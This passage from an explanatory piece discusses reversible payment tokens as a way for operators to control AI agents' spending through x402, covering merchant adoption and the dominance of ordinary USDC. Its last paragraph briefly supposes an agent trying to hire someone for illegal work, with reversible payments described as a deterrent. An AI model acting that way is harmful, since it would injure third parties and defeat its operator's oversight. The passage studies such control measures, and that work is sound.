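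Wang and colleagues replied more optimistically in 2022 that two people can swap one reversible token for another immediately, because if one side of the trade is reversed, the other can be too. Only swaps into money whose transfers can't be reversed have to wait. Once a few important tokens were reversible, issuers of other tokens would have a reason to make theirs reversible too, and the waiting would become less of a problem.

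Sellers will accept reversible payments when enough customers use them. American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges, but shops took cards anyway because their customers wanted to pay that way. An agent's suppliers are under no such pressure to accept reversible tokens. Nearly all agent payments through x402 are in ordinary USDC, and no comparable market in reversible tokens has appeared since the Stanford proposal.

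An operator could still limit an agent to reversible payments. Some honest suppliers would turn the agent away or charge more. Anyone the agent tried to hire for something illegal would have more reason to refuse, because they would have to defend the payment before judges if the operator disputed it in time.
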